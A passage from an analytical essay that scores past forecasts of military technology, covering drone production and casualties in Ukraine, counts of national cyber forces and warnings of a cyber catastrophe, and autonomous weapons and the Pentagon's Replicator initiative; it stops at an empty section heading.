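The main counterexample is the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, in which drones destroyed a great deal of Armenian armour and artillery. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) answered in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones are subject to the same contest between hiding and finding as other aircraft, and succeed where the defence is weak or badly run. This fits Armenia's ageing air defences, but it also makes the sceptical claim harder to refute, because any drone success can count as evidence that the defence was weak.

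The Gillis were wrong about armed groups. Islamic State fitted grenades to commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The head of US Special Operations Command said in 2017 that the group had for a time held the advantage in the airspace below American aircraft. In January 2024 a militia drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The Houthis in Yemen have fired one-way drones at ships in the Red Sea, and several sides in Sudan's civil war now use drones.

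### The small explosive drone as a missed development

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers into a target using video from its onboard camera. It grew out of hobby drone racing. FPV drones appeared in large numbers on the Ukrainian front in 2023, and within about two years they had become one of the most important weapons of the war.

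A few people came close to forecasting the small armed drones used in Ukraine. The RAND study warned that small drones "could become the next IEDs", the improvised roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan. It described insurgents flying large numbers of them at American troops and listed jamming and low lethality as their weaknesses. But it defined a drone as an aircraft designed to be recovered and treated one-way drones as a kind of cruise missile, so FPV drones fell largely outside its main analysis. Horowitz and colleagues cited an Islamic State drone that killed two Kurdish soldiers in October 2016 as a sign of what militants might do. CNAS's *A World of Proliferated Drones*, a project from the 2010s, told readers to prepare for a "drone-saturated world".

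T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, probably came closest to predicting the small-drone war in Ukraine. From 2014 he argued that large numbers of small, cheap, smart weapons would defeat small numbers of expensive ones, and that this would help weak states as well as insurgents. He said more about the direction of change than about its timing. Hardly anyone else expected a regular army to make cheap drones its main weapon. Most writers assumed they would be a tool for terrorists, although Ukrainian units had been dropping explosives from drones since 2015.

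Horowitz and colleagues were wise to add a caveat about future drones, but the drones that changed the war were not advanced. They were slow, easy to see and flown one at a time by a person with a radio, and their advantage was their low price. Market forecasters also underestimated the scale of spending. The Teal Group, a consultancy that RAND cited, expected worldwide spending on military drones to reach $11.4 billion in 2022. In 2025 Ukraine alone set aside about $18.5 billion for drones made by its own companies, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw.

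### Targets and output in Ukraine and Russia

In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024. He later recalled that many people had doubted it.

| Year | What was promised or expected | Result | Result ÷ promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 million drones made | 2.2 million | 2.2 |
| 2025 | More than 4.5 million drones made | 4 to 5 million | 0.9 to 1.1 |
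| 2025 | About 4.5 million FPV drones bought | About 3 million received | 0.67 |
| 2026 | More than 7 million drones made | About 10 million, by Zelensky's forecast | 1.4 |

The 2024 output figure and the first 2025 expectation come from OSW, which published the expectation in October 2025. Most of the year was over by then, so the close match is not impressive. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* puts 2025 production at 4 million, and Army Technology (2026) puts it at four to five million. In March 2025 the Defence Ministry announced a plan to buy 4.5 million FPV drones. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), citing the defence minister, reports that about 3 million were delivered by the end of the year, nearly two and a half times the 2024 figure. Ukraine thus roughly met expectations for production in 2025 but missed its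 purchasing plan by a third.

Serhii Boiev, a deputy defence minister, announced the 2026 target at a conference on military aid, where he also said Ukraine needed $120 billion for the year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*. Officials asking for money have reason to present the industry as large and growing. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and set a new target of 20 million.

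Purchasing figures make the 10 million plausible. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270% in deliveries, not 370% in production as the headline says. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so it would supply about 8.9 million in 2026 if the same multiple held for FPV drones and for the whole year.

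Nearly all of these drones are small. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and wanted to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, long-range drones would be about 1% of a yearly output of 10 million. At 10 million a year, Ukraine makes as many drones in seven hours as the Pentagon owned in 2010.

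Russian figures are scarcer. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russia had supplied about 140,000 drones to its forces in 2023 and would make nearly ten times as many in 2024. The following April he put the 2024 total at more than 1.5 million, about 1.1 times the target, although a target announced in September is easy to meet by December. Ukrainian counts of Russian drones hit give a rough lower limit for 2026. Ukrainian units hit 408,000 between January and late October, including more than 35,000 of the Shahed type, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). The ministry checks the hits on video, but it has an interest in reporting a high number.

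Ukraine produced 2.2 times its target, whereas the American programmes usually delivered late or not at all. But Ukraine's targets covered only a year or so, which makes them much easier to meet than a target ten years away. The target was also too low as a forecast, as were the Pentagon's estimates for GPS receivers and JDAM kits.

### How many casualties drones cause

Estimates of the share of Russian losses caused by drones range from 60% to 80%, but they measure different things. OSW attributes 70 to 80% of Russian killed and wounded to drones of all kinds, citing a March 2025 New York Times article. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in December 2025 that drones carried out about 60% of all strikes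 on Russian targets, which is a share of attacks rather than casualties.

The council that published the 60% figure oversees the defence policy that produced the drones. Ukraine also rewards its drone units for hits confirmed on video with points they can exchange for equipment. The cameras probably inflate the drones' share as well, because a drone films its own attack, while an artillery crew often doesn't see where its shell lands. A drone that finishes off a tank already disabled by a mine may get all the credit. But independent reporting also describes drones as the main danger at the front, so they probably do cause more than half of Russian casualties, though the exact percentage is unreliable.

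OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets because of armour and jamming. At $500 per drone, that still means only $1,250 to $2,500 in drones for each target destroyed.

### Why adoption took months

Laser-guided bombs worked in 1968, but the US Air Force did not commit to them until after 1991. Russia first brought fibre-optic drones to the front in the summer of 2024 and was using them on a large scale by early 2025. These drones trail a cable that makes them immune to jamming. Ukraine had tried similar drones in 2023 but dropped them. It tested them again in March 2025 and delivered the first to units in April.

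The Ukrainian army turned to FPV drones in 2023 partly because it was running out of artillery shells. This fits well with Watts's rule, drawn from guided weapons, that a force adopts new weapons early when its old ones cannot do the job. The Pentagon's combat drones had to compete with good crewed aircraft, while Ukraine's FPV drones often filled in for guns that had no ammunition.

Civilian factories, mostly in China, already made huge numbers of the motors, batteries, cameras and radio links that small drones need, and volunteers assembled the drones in home workshops with donated money. OSW counted 41 new Ukrainian aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and drones accounted for nearly all of the growth. Gilli and Gilli had treated industry as an obstacle to adopting drones because they were thinking of Reapers, which need specialised sensors and satellite links. Ukraine's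 weak point is still its dependence on Chinese parts. Ukrainian companies make only 25% of the flight controllers and 14% of the electric motors that domestic FPV drones need, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

Ukraine also had to change how it bought weapons. In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates for drone models, which slowed purchases and gave officials new opportunities for corruption. By mid-2025 it had started an online system through which brigades order directly from manufacturers. Mukhina (2026), in a November article for the news site Euromaidan Press, reported that units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment through the system and that items in stock arrived in about eight days. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approved 650 new drone models for use in under nine months of 2026, 231 of them with fibre-optic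 control, according to its *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026).

Drones could be adopted quickly partly because losing them had limited consequences. In 2024 jamming may have stopped up to 75% of the drones on both sides, but these losses killed no pilots, and the next batch could use a different frequency. The speed also led to disorder, and in 2025 the drone branch of the armed forces was operating more than 250 models, with uneven quality and inconsistent procedures.

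Ukraine faced the organisational obstacles that the Gillis described and overcame them quickly, though even in a war for survival, reorganising took longer than fielding the first drones. It formed drone assault companies in early 2023 and a separate branch for unmanned systems in June 2024. According to OSW, Syrskyi had underestimated drones and resisted the plans of the branch's first commander.

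### Whether tactics changed

When Biddle argued in 2023 that the fighting in Ukraine resembled the world wars, FPV drones were only beginning to appear, so his evidence on tank losses mostly predates their spread. His underlying claim, that armies survive heavy firepower by dispersing and hiding, can still be tested against later events.

Much of what happened by 2026 fits this view. Both armies pulled tanks and artillery back several kilometres from the front, and Russian infantry now attacks in small, scattered groups. Artillery caused more than half of the casualties in many armies of the world wars, so the fact that a new weapon causes most casualties does not by itself prove that it has transformed tactics. OSW calls the growth of Ukraine's drone industry a technological revolution but expects drones to remain a complement to conventional weapons, because anti-tank missiles and artillery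 still do much to stop Russian breakthroughs.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Biddle's argument. Ukraine has tried to create a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which drones attack anything that moves, which makes it dangerous to move supplies and the wounded even far behind the trenches. Ground robots have taken over some of this transport, and Ukrainian units received almost 15,000 of them in 2025. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that trench crews of several dozen used to defend. Those sources have an interest in making this claim because Ukraine is short of soldiers.

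Biddle's argument has weakened most in what it says about hiding. His best example, the American failure to find most of al-Qaeda's positions in Operation Anaconda, dates from 2002, when sensors were few and expensive. In Ukraine a platoon can keep a camera over the same field all day, and the drone that finds a soldier can attack him, or another can do so a few minutes later.

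## Cyber weapons and cyber forces

Officials and scholars have been forecasting cyber war since the early 1990s, whereas hardly anyone forecast that armies would use small drones by the million. A cyber weapon is software that disrupts or damages an opponent's computers or the machinery they control. The forecasts combine three claims that need separate scores: that many states would build military units for cyber operations, that armed forces would attack computers in wartime, and that such attacks would decide wars or cause a national catastrophe. The first has partly come true, the second has come true, and the third has so far failed.

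John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND popularised the word "cyberwar" with their 1993 essay "Cyberwar Is Coming!", which suggested that cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg was to the twentieth. They used the word for warfare in which an army organises itself around information, so that it knows a great deal about the enemy while the enemy knows little about it. Their historical model was the thirteenth-century Mongol cavalry. Understood this way, the forecast resembles Krepinevich's, and the speed with which Ukrainian units now find and attack targets partly supports it. Later writers mostly used the word more narrowly, for attacks on computers alone.

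The essay gave no date, but in 1998 Arquilla published a short story in Wired called "The Great Cyberwar of 2002". About ten years after he coined the term "cyberwar", he was still explaining how to avoid such a war in the Heise interview *Be Prepared*.

### How many states have cyber forces

For years the most quoted figure was 120 countries. GAO used it in 1996, according to the Minnesota Daily, and the security company McAfee used it again in 2007, according to the Mail & Guardian's *World faces threat of 'cyber cold war'*. In 2009 McAfee's chief executive said "at least 20 countries" had made significant investments in cyber warfare. Barrett (2009), in *McAfee Outlines Growing Cyber Warfare Threat*, noted that a company selling security software has an interest in documenting such threats. In January 2017 American intelligence chiefs told the Senate the figure was more than 30, according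 to SC Media's *Intel officials*.

None of these counts came with a full public list of countries, so outsiders could not check them. The political scientist Jason Blessing made such a list for his doctoral dissertation, *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (2020). He checked all 172 United Nations members with active armed forces for a military organisation with the capability and authority to run computer network operations, which include defending networks, spying through them and attacking them. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, counted only states that had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command.

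| Date of count | Who counted | What they counted | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | GAO | Have or are developing computer attack capabilities | About 120 |
| 2000–2004 | Blessing | Have a military cyber force | 7 |
| 2007 | Blessing | Have a military cyber force | 10 |
| 2007 | McAfee | Are developing ways to use the internet as a weapon | About 120 |
| 2009 | McAfee's chief executive | Have invested significantly in cyber warfare | At least 20 |
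| Late 2016 | US intelligence chiefs | Are developing offensive capabilities | More than 30 |
| 2018 | Blessing | Have a military cyber force | 61 |
| 2022 | Smeets | Have publicly set up a cyber command | Over 40 |

In 2007 McAfee's figure was twelve times Blessing's. Part of the difference is legitimate, because a civilian intelligence agency can develop attack software without a military unit, and "developing" could describe a few officers with a small budget. But the official figure fell by about three quarters between 1996 and 2016 while the number of cyber forces rose steeply, so the early counts were probably much too high.

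The 1996 figure does better as a forecast of where the trend would end. After 22 years, the 61 forces Blessing counted were 51% of that figure of 120. The seven early forces belonged to the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. Between four and five states joined them each year from 2007 to 2018, and the share of militaries with a cyber force rose from 5.8% to 35.5%. A forecaster in the 1990s who said only that many states would build such units was right, though few did so for the first ten years or more.

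Most of these forces were modest. In 2018 only 16 of the 61 reported directly to a defence minister or chief of defence, and about 55% of the total belonged to intelligence, signals or support branches. States copied the idea of a cyber force but did not follow any one country's design. The United States used a series of temporary task forces before it created Cyber Command in 2010, and made it a fully independent command only in 2017. Pernik (2018) concluded in *Preparing for Cyber Conflict* that military cyber forces had grown gradually over several decades, despite media talk of an arms race.

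### Why a command is not a capability

The number of cyber commands is a poor guide to how many states can carry out cyber attacks, because a government can create a command by renaming a signals unit and appointing a general. Smeets lists five things a state needs: people, ways to exploit weaknesses in software, tools, infrastructure and an organisation to run them. People are the most important. Besides programmers, an effective force needs linguists, analysts who understand the target country, lawyers, planners who can connect an operation to a political aim, and staff to coordinate with the rest of the armed forces.

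Infrastructure is expensive too. Operators need somewhere to practise and to test tools before using them, because software that works on one network may fail or spread out of control on another. They also need up-to-date knowledge of the networks they expect to attack, which takes years to gather. An air force can buy a drone from Turkey with training included, but much of what a cyber force needs is specific to one target.

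Few governments pay for all of this. Smeets's *NATO Allies' Offensive Cyber Policy* reports that most NATO allies ran their cyber commands on a few million a year, too little for effective operations. Nakayama's (2023) review of his book, *No shortcuts*, reports that only a few states, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out operations. The Washington think tank CEPA found that little had changed in the five years after 2020, with a handful of NATO members still responsible for the alliance's offensive work.

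Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* gives a much larger estimate, citing a policy brief that counted at least 40 states conducting cyber attacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. But "cyber attack" often includes theft of information, and spying on a ministry's email is far easier than disabling a country's power supply on the day of an invasion. Even if ten states can do the latter, they are less than a sixth of Blessing's 61. The forecast that cyber forces would spread was therefore reasonably accurate about the creation of units but inaccurate about routine offensive use, the step that matters most in a war.

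### Cyber Command's 133 teams

US Cyber Command made a promise specific enough to calculate a slip ratio. From 2013 it built a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams to defend military networks, protect critical infrastructure and support commanders with offensive operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's Force Takes Shape* reports that the head of Cyber Command, Admiral Michael Rogers, told senators in September 2016 that the teams had 6,187 members. By June 2016, 46 teams had reached full operational capability.

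| Milestone for all 133 teams | Due | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational capability | 30 September 2016 | 132 teams on time, the last one in October 2016 |
| Full operational capability | 30 September 2018 | Announced on 17 May 2018 |

The Cyber Mission Force reached initial operational capability (Defense Mirror, *US Cyber Force Achieves Initial Operational Capability*) and then full operational capability (U.S. Cyber Command, 2018, *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability*). The Army's teams were fully operational in September 2017, the Navy's in October and the Marine Corps' in January 2018 (Bertuca, 2018, *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational*). The Air Force's teams were last, on 11 May 2018, more than four months before the September deadline (Biermann, 2018, *Air Force Cyber Mission Force teams reach full operational capability*). Pernik's report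 gives the deadline, September 2018, as the date of full capability.

Counting from January 2013, the command promised full capability in 69 months and reached it in about 64.5, a slip ratio of 0.93. Counting from December 2013 gives 0.92, so not knowing the start month hardly affects the result. The choice of deadline matters more. This calculation uses the deadline in force in 2016, three years into the build-up, and if the original plan set an earlier one, the ratio would be higher, possibly above 1.

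Cyber Command beat its date for forming the force, which few other American programmes in this comparison did, but it had several advantages. A team consists mostly of people, and the services could transfer some of them from existing signals and intelligence units. The command did not have to develop a new aircraft, and the number of teams stayed at 133. It also judged for itself when a team was ready. In 2019 GAO reported that by November 2018 many of the teams no longer had all the trained staff that full capability required, so the command had not yet shown that it could sustain the force.

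### Ukraine before and after February 2022

The forecast that armed forces would use cyber attacks in war came true well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hackers blocked government websites during Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, and in 2016 US Cyber Command disrupted Islamic State's use of the internet in an operation called Glowing Symphony. Before the 2022 invasion, however, it was still unclear how much such attacks could achieve.

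Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, some writers predicted that cyber attacks could have dramatic effects. An article in War on the Rocks quotes one who thought Vladimir Putin would probably use massive cyber and electronic attacks to create "shock and awe" and make Ukraine's defences or will to fight collapse. Another thought a destructive campaign could push Kyiv into concessions. Jason Healey, an American cyber security expert, suggested that a large enough attack on computers in the United States might make Washington back down. The article also quotes sceptics, so these views were not a consensus.

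Russia did carry out large-scale cyber attacks. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some the Ukrainian military relied on. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian organisations in roughly the first six weeks of the war. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million subscribers, some of them for days.

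Ukraine's government computer emergency team recorded about 2,200 incidents in 2022, 2,500 in 2023 and 4,300 in 2024. Over those years, the number that Ukrainian officials classed as critical or high-severity fell from more than 1,000 to fewer than 100. Russian hackers also turned from destroying data towards long-term spying in support of their army. These figures cover only incidents that Ukraine detected and chose to publish, and a government at war has reason to hide successful attacks on its forces. Even so, the government kept functioning, and no cyber attack visibly changed the course of the war.

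Attacks on Ukraine's power grid give the clearest comparison between hacking and bombing. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In November 2022, after weeks of missile and drone strikes, Zelensky said about 10 million people were without power. Once Russia was willing to bomb power stations, hacking them offered little further advantage. A missile strike doesn't require months of secret preparation inside the target's network, and replacing a destroyed transformer takes far longer than restoring software.

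Ukraine was also better prepared than many forecasters assumed. It had eight years of experience with Russian attacks, moved government data to servers abroad, and received help from Western governments and technology companies. Russia planned for a short war and may have wanted to capture the phone and power networks intact. These conditions were specific to Ukraine, so cyberattacks could do more damage to a less prepared country.

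Earlier evidence also suggested that cyber operations rarely force governments to give in. Gomez (2018), writing for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, found that less than 5% of cyber operations meant to coerce another state achieved their aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared Russia's cyber attacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure with bombing campaigns against power supplies, which have a poor record of coercing governments. It cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who attributed the lasting appeal of such bombing partly to demand for "cheap solutions to difficult foreign policy problems."

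### Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor

Forecasts of a catastrophic cyber attack are older than most cyber forces. The American security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. In 1997 John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, used the same comparison and said there would be an electronic attack on the United States at some point.

Defence Secretary Leon Panetta gave the best-known version of this warning in New York on 11 October 2012, in a speech transcribed in Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*. He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down power across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor", which would destroy property, kill people and paralyse the nation. His evidence included a virus that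 had destroyed the data on more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. He also asked his audience to help persuade Congress to pass a stalled cyber security bill.

Panetta gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the speech as a hit or a miss. By December 2026 no cyber attack had come close to what he described. The most expensive attack was probably NotPetya in 2017, when Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world. It caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate, and no confirmed deaths.

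The years without a catastrophic attack allow a rough test of how likely one was. If the chance had been 10% a year since Hamre spoke in 1997, the United States would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through the next 29 years without one. At 2% a year, that chance would have been about 56%. The record is strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent, but it doesn't refute the view that one was unlikely and still worth preventing. Better defences, perhaps prompted by the warnings, may also have averted some attacks.

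Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, rejected the whole idea eight months before Panetta's speech. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Rid (2012) defined cyber war as a potentially lethal, political act of force, carried out through malicious code to make an opponent do something. He argued that no known attack met all these conditions and that none was likely to. He classed politically motivated cyber attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers.

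In *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, his colleague John Stone replied that an act of war can break things without killing anyone. By the standard in Stone (2012), a cyber attack that wrecked machinery could be an act of war. One example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. The two men defined an act of war differently, so they could disagree about whether an attack was one even if they agreed on the facts.

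By his own definition of war, Rid's forecast has held up well for almost fifteen years. The hardest test is Ukraine, where Russia has launched cyber attacks on power and communications during a very lethal war, but missiles, shells and drones have caused nearly all the deaths. The rise in cyber incidents there is compatible with Rid's view that such attacks amount to sabotage and spying, and he did not predict that armies would ignore them. His definition does exclude some dangers. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that delays caused by a criminal cyber attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death, which would not count as war because no state had sought it for a political purpose.

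O'Hanlon missed how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, while those who predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" overestimated the danger. Military dependence on computers did become a serious weakness, but it has led to constant theft and disruption rather than a single paralysing attack.

### Optimism inside Cyber Command

The people who assess cyber coercion for governments ought to know if it rarely works. *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion* (Demarest, Jost and Schub, 2024) tested what such people believe with a survey experiment inside US Cyber Command. The researchers randomly varied the type of weapon a state used to coerce an opponent in a scenario, then compared the answers. They later repeated the study with members of the American public.

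Cyber Command's staff were more optimistic than the public about coercion in every domain, not only in cyberspace. The researchers attribute this to organisational culture rather than to technical expertise or the staff's interest in promoting their own weapons. Who makes an assessment could affect the result more than which weapon they assess.

This complicates the explanation that officials exaggerate a technology to win money for it. Staff who were only promoting their own programme should have rated cyber weapons well above other weapons. A general belief that coercion works would be harder to correct, because an office with no budget at stake might share it. The comparison with the public is limited because the public may be too pessimistic, and people who already believe in coercion may be more likely to join a military command. The study did not test whether the beliefs were correct,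 but Gomez's figure of less than 5% suggests that the optimists were further from the truth.

### What AI-assisted intrusion changes

Nearly all of this evidence dates from when skilled people had to do most of the work of breaking into a network. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Models have improved considerably since then.

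AI does most to strengthen the forecast that many states would acquire offensive capabilities. Smeets's argument rests largely on the shortage of skilled people, and AI can now do part of the work of programmers, testers, linguists and analysts. A criminal group, or a state with a few million a year to spend, could therefore achieve more than one would expect from its budget. The number of official commands will be an even poorer guide to who can attack, and the old figure of 120 countries may prove right even if fewer than 120 have cyber forces.

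AI helps less with the other parts of Smeets's list. It can't decide an attack's political goal, and some targets still require a person on site. For Stuxnet, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel gather intelligence on the Iranian centrifuges.

Armed forces will probably attack computers more often in future wars, and with less preparation. Russia's specialists had time to attack only some Ukrainian networks, and AI that did part of their work would relax that limit. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, but they can't always install the fixes quickly. Smeets reports that vendors took an average of 150 days to fix flaws in the systems that control industrial equipment, compared with just over a month for web applications, and operators may then take much longer to install the fix. Power and water companies may therefore benefit from AI more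 slowly than their attackers.

The lack of a cyber catastrophe since 1997 is now a weaker guide to the risk of one. Panetta's worst case involved several simultaneous attacks on critical infrastructure, which AI makes easier. A forecaster should therefore put the yearly risk above what the record up to 2025 suggests, though by how much is a guess. The case for decisive cyber coercion has changed less. Ukraine's government did not give in when missiles left millions of people without electricity, and a government that can withstand that may also withstand faster hackers.

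## Autonomous weapons and the Replicator deadline

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Forecasts of when such weapons would arrive have ranged from a few years to several decades. They are hard to score because some weapons already fitted the definition when people made the forecasts. The Pentagon's promises to buy cheap unmanned systems in bulk are easier to score. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands within two years under its Replicator initiative, but by the deadline it had fielded hundreds.

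### Predictions from 2009, 2012 and 2015

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, published in 2009, predicted that computers would speed up combat so much that people would supervise a drone's decisions instead of approving each one. It expected artificial intelligence to eventually let aircraft make combat decisions without human input, but it made lethal decisions conditional on political and military leaders first settling the legal and ethical questions. That forecast can't be shown wrong before 2047, and even then only if leaders have settled those questions.

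Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, reported in *Losing Humanity* (November 2012) that some military and robotics experts expected such weapons to be possible within 20 to 30 years, or by 2032 to 2042. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which said that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria.

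Software that recognises objects in images improved very quickly between 2012 and 2015, which probably explains much of the change. Both estimates were about what engineers could build, and neither gave a date by which armies would buy the weapons in large numbers.

### Weapons that already pick their targets

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the Pentagon issued a directive with much the same definition of an autonomous weapon as the one above. Several weapons already in service met that definition. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 deployed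 systems in 2017 that could detect and attack targets without human intervention.

Human Rights Watch classed systems like Phalanx as automatic defences, a forerunner of the weapons it feared. The distinction is reasonable, since a gun that shoots at fast objects approaching a ship has a much simpler task than a drone looking for soldiers in a town. But the forecast's score then depends on which weapons a grader counts as autonomous.

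| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Estimate of 2032 to 2042 | "Within years" of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weapon that picks its own targets | By 1980 | Out of date when published | Already true |
| A small drone that can find and attack vehicles or people by type | On sale by about 2020 | At least 12 years too late | Correct |
| Routine use of such drones by an armed force | Reported but disputed | Not yet due | Not forecast |

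Whether the 20-year estimate succeeded also depends on the scoring rule. If the arrival date is 2020, the estimate counts as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule but a miss under Fye and colleagues' rule, which would accept only dates from 2026 to 2038.

### Disputed reports from Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating forces in Libya a year earlier. The panel said these weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability. It didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that its users had switched on the autonomous mode, but many news reports presented the attack as the first time a machine had chosen to kill a person. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator gave the command.

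In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked Russian vehicles without human supervision, though only on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select its own targets. Both sources had an interest in their claims, since Saker was selling its drone and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon. Outsiders can't tell from a wreck or a video whether a person approved the strike, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator.

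There is better evidence for terminal guidance, a more limited kind of autonomy in which software steers a drone over the last few hundred metres after its pilot has locked onto a target. The attack can then succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She also reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its total. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, less than 1% of that year's output of at least four million drones.

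American drones have moved in the same direction. Neros, a leading supplier, introduced a drone in 2026 that flies without satellite navigation to a target its operator has selected, according to the investment research company Sacra. Because a person still picks the target, it isn't an autonomous weapon. It works much like the Maverick missile of the 1970s, which homed on whatever the pilot had locked it onto, but costs far less.

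Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want more autonomous drones, but fibre-optic cables also get around jamming, and they leave the pilot in control until impact. Whether armies routinely use drones that search for their own targets therefore depends partly on how well cables keep working, a factor that neither the 2012 report nor the 2015 letter discussed.

### Replicator's two years

In August 2023, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon effort to counter China's larger forces by fielding cheap unmanned systems in bulk. She promised "multiple thousands" of them, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months, which meant between February and August 2025. The Pentagon described them as autonomous and "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, wanted such drones to create a "hellscape"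 around Taiwan that would stop a Chinese invasion.

Hicks later put the cost at $1 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). If all of that had been spent on 3,000 systems, each would have cost about $333,000, several hundred times as much as a Ukrainian FPV drone. One of the first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a drone that a soldier launches from a tube and steers to a target he has chosen. In this programme, "autonomous" mostly described how the systems would fly or sail, and did not mean that every system would choose its own targets.

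DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes T. S. Allen, who ran the drone half of Replicator until the summer of 2025, as saying his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters". A Congressional Research Service report that September also put the number in the hundreds, citing a former defence official. Both accounts may come from the same person. The Pentagon confirmed neither, and it kept the exact goal secret, even from some of the companies making the drones.

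The exact figures are secret, so Replicator's score can only be a range. The smallest number that could fairly be called "multiple thousands" is 2,000, and "hundreds" means 200 to 999. Replicator therefore delivered between 10% and 50% of the lowest possible goal. If the goal was 5,000, it delivered between 4% and 20%.

### The case for Replicator

Allen added that there were "thousands more on contract" and still being produced when he left. Replicator may have come close to its target by the deadline if ordered systems are counted. That would be a real achievement in two years by the standards of American weapon programmes. But Hicks had promised fielded systems, and drones that haven't been delivered can't deter an invasion.

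Supporters also argue that, besides delivering drones, Replicator was meant to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly and to leave behind a process that others could repeat. This aim predates the missed deadline, since officials described it at the launch and the name "Replicator" refers to it. Doug Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology and managed Replicator, until August 2025. That November he welcomed Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan to overhaul procurement as a sign that the change was reaching "the next level".

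Hegseth took up several of the same ideas, including fast contracts and a preference for new companies. Replicator's share of the credit is hard to judge, because the war in Ukraine was providing widely visible evidence for the same ideas at the time, and Hegseth's Pentagon closed Replicator down. An aim like "showing that speed is possible" also has no number or date, so its supporters can always say it succeeded.

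### Who blamed whom

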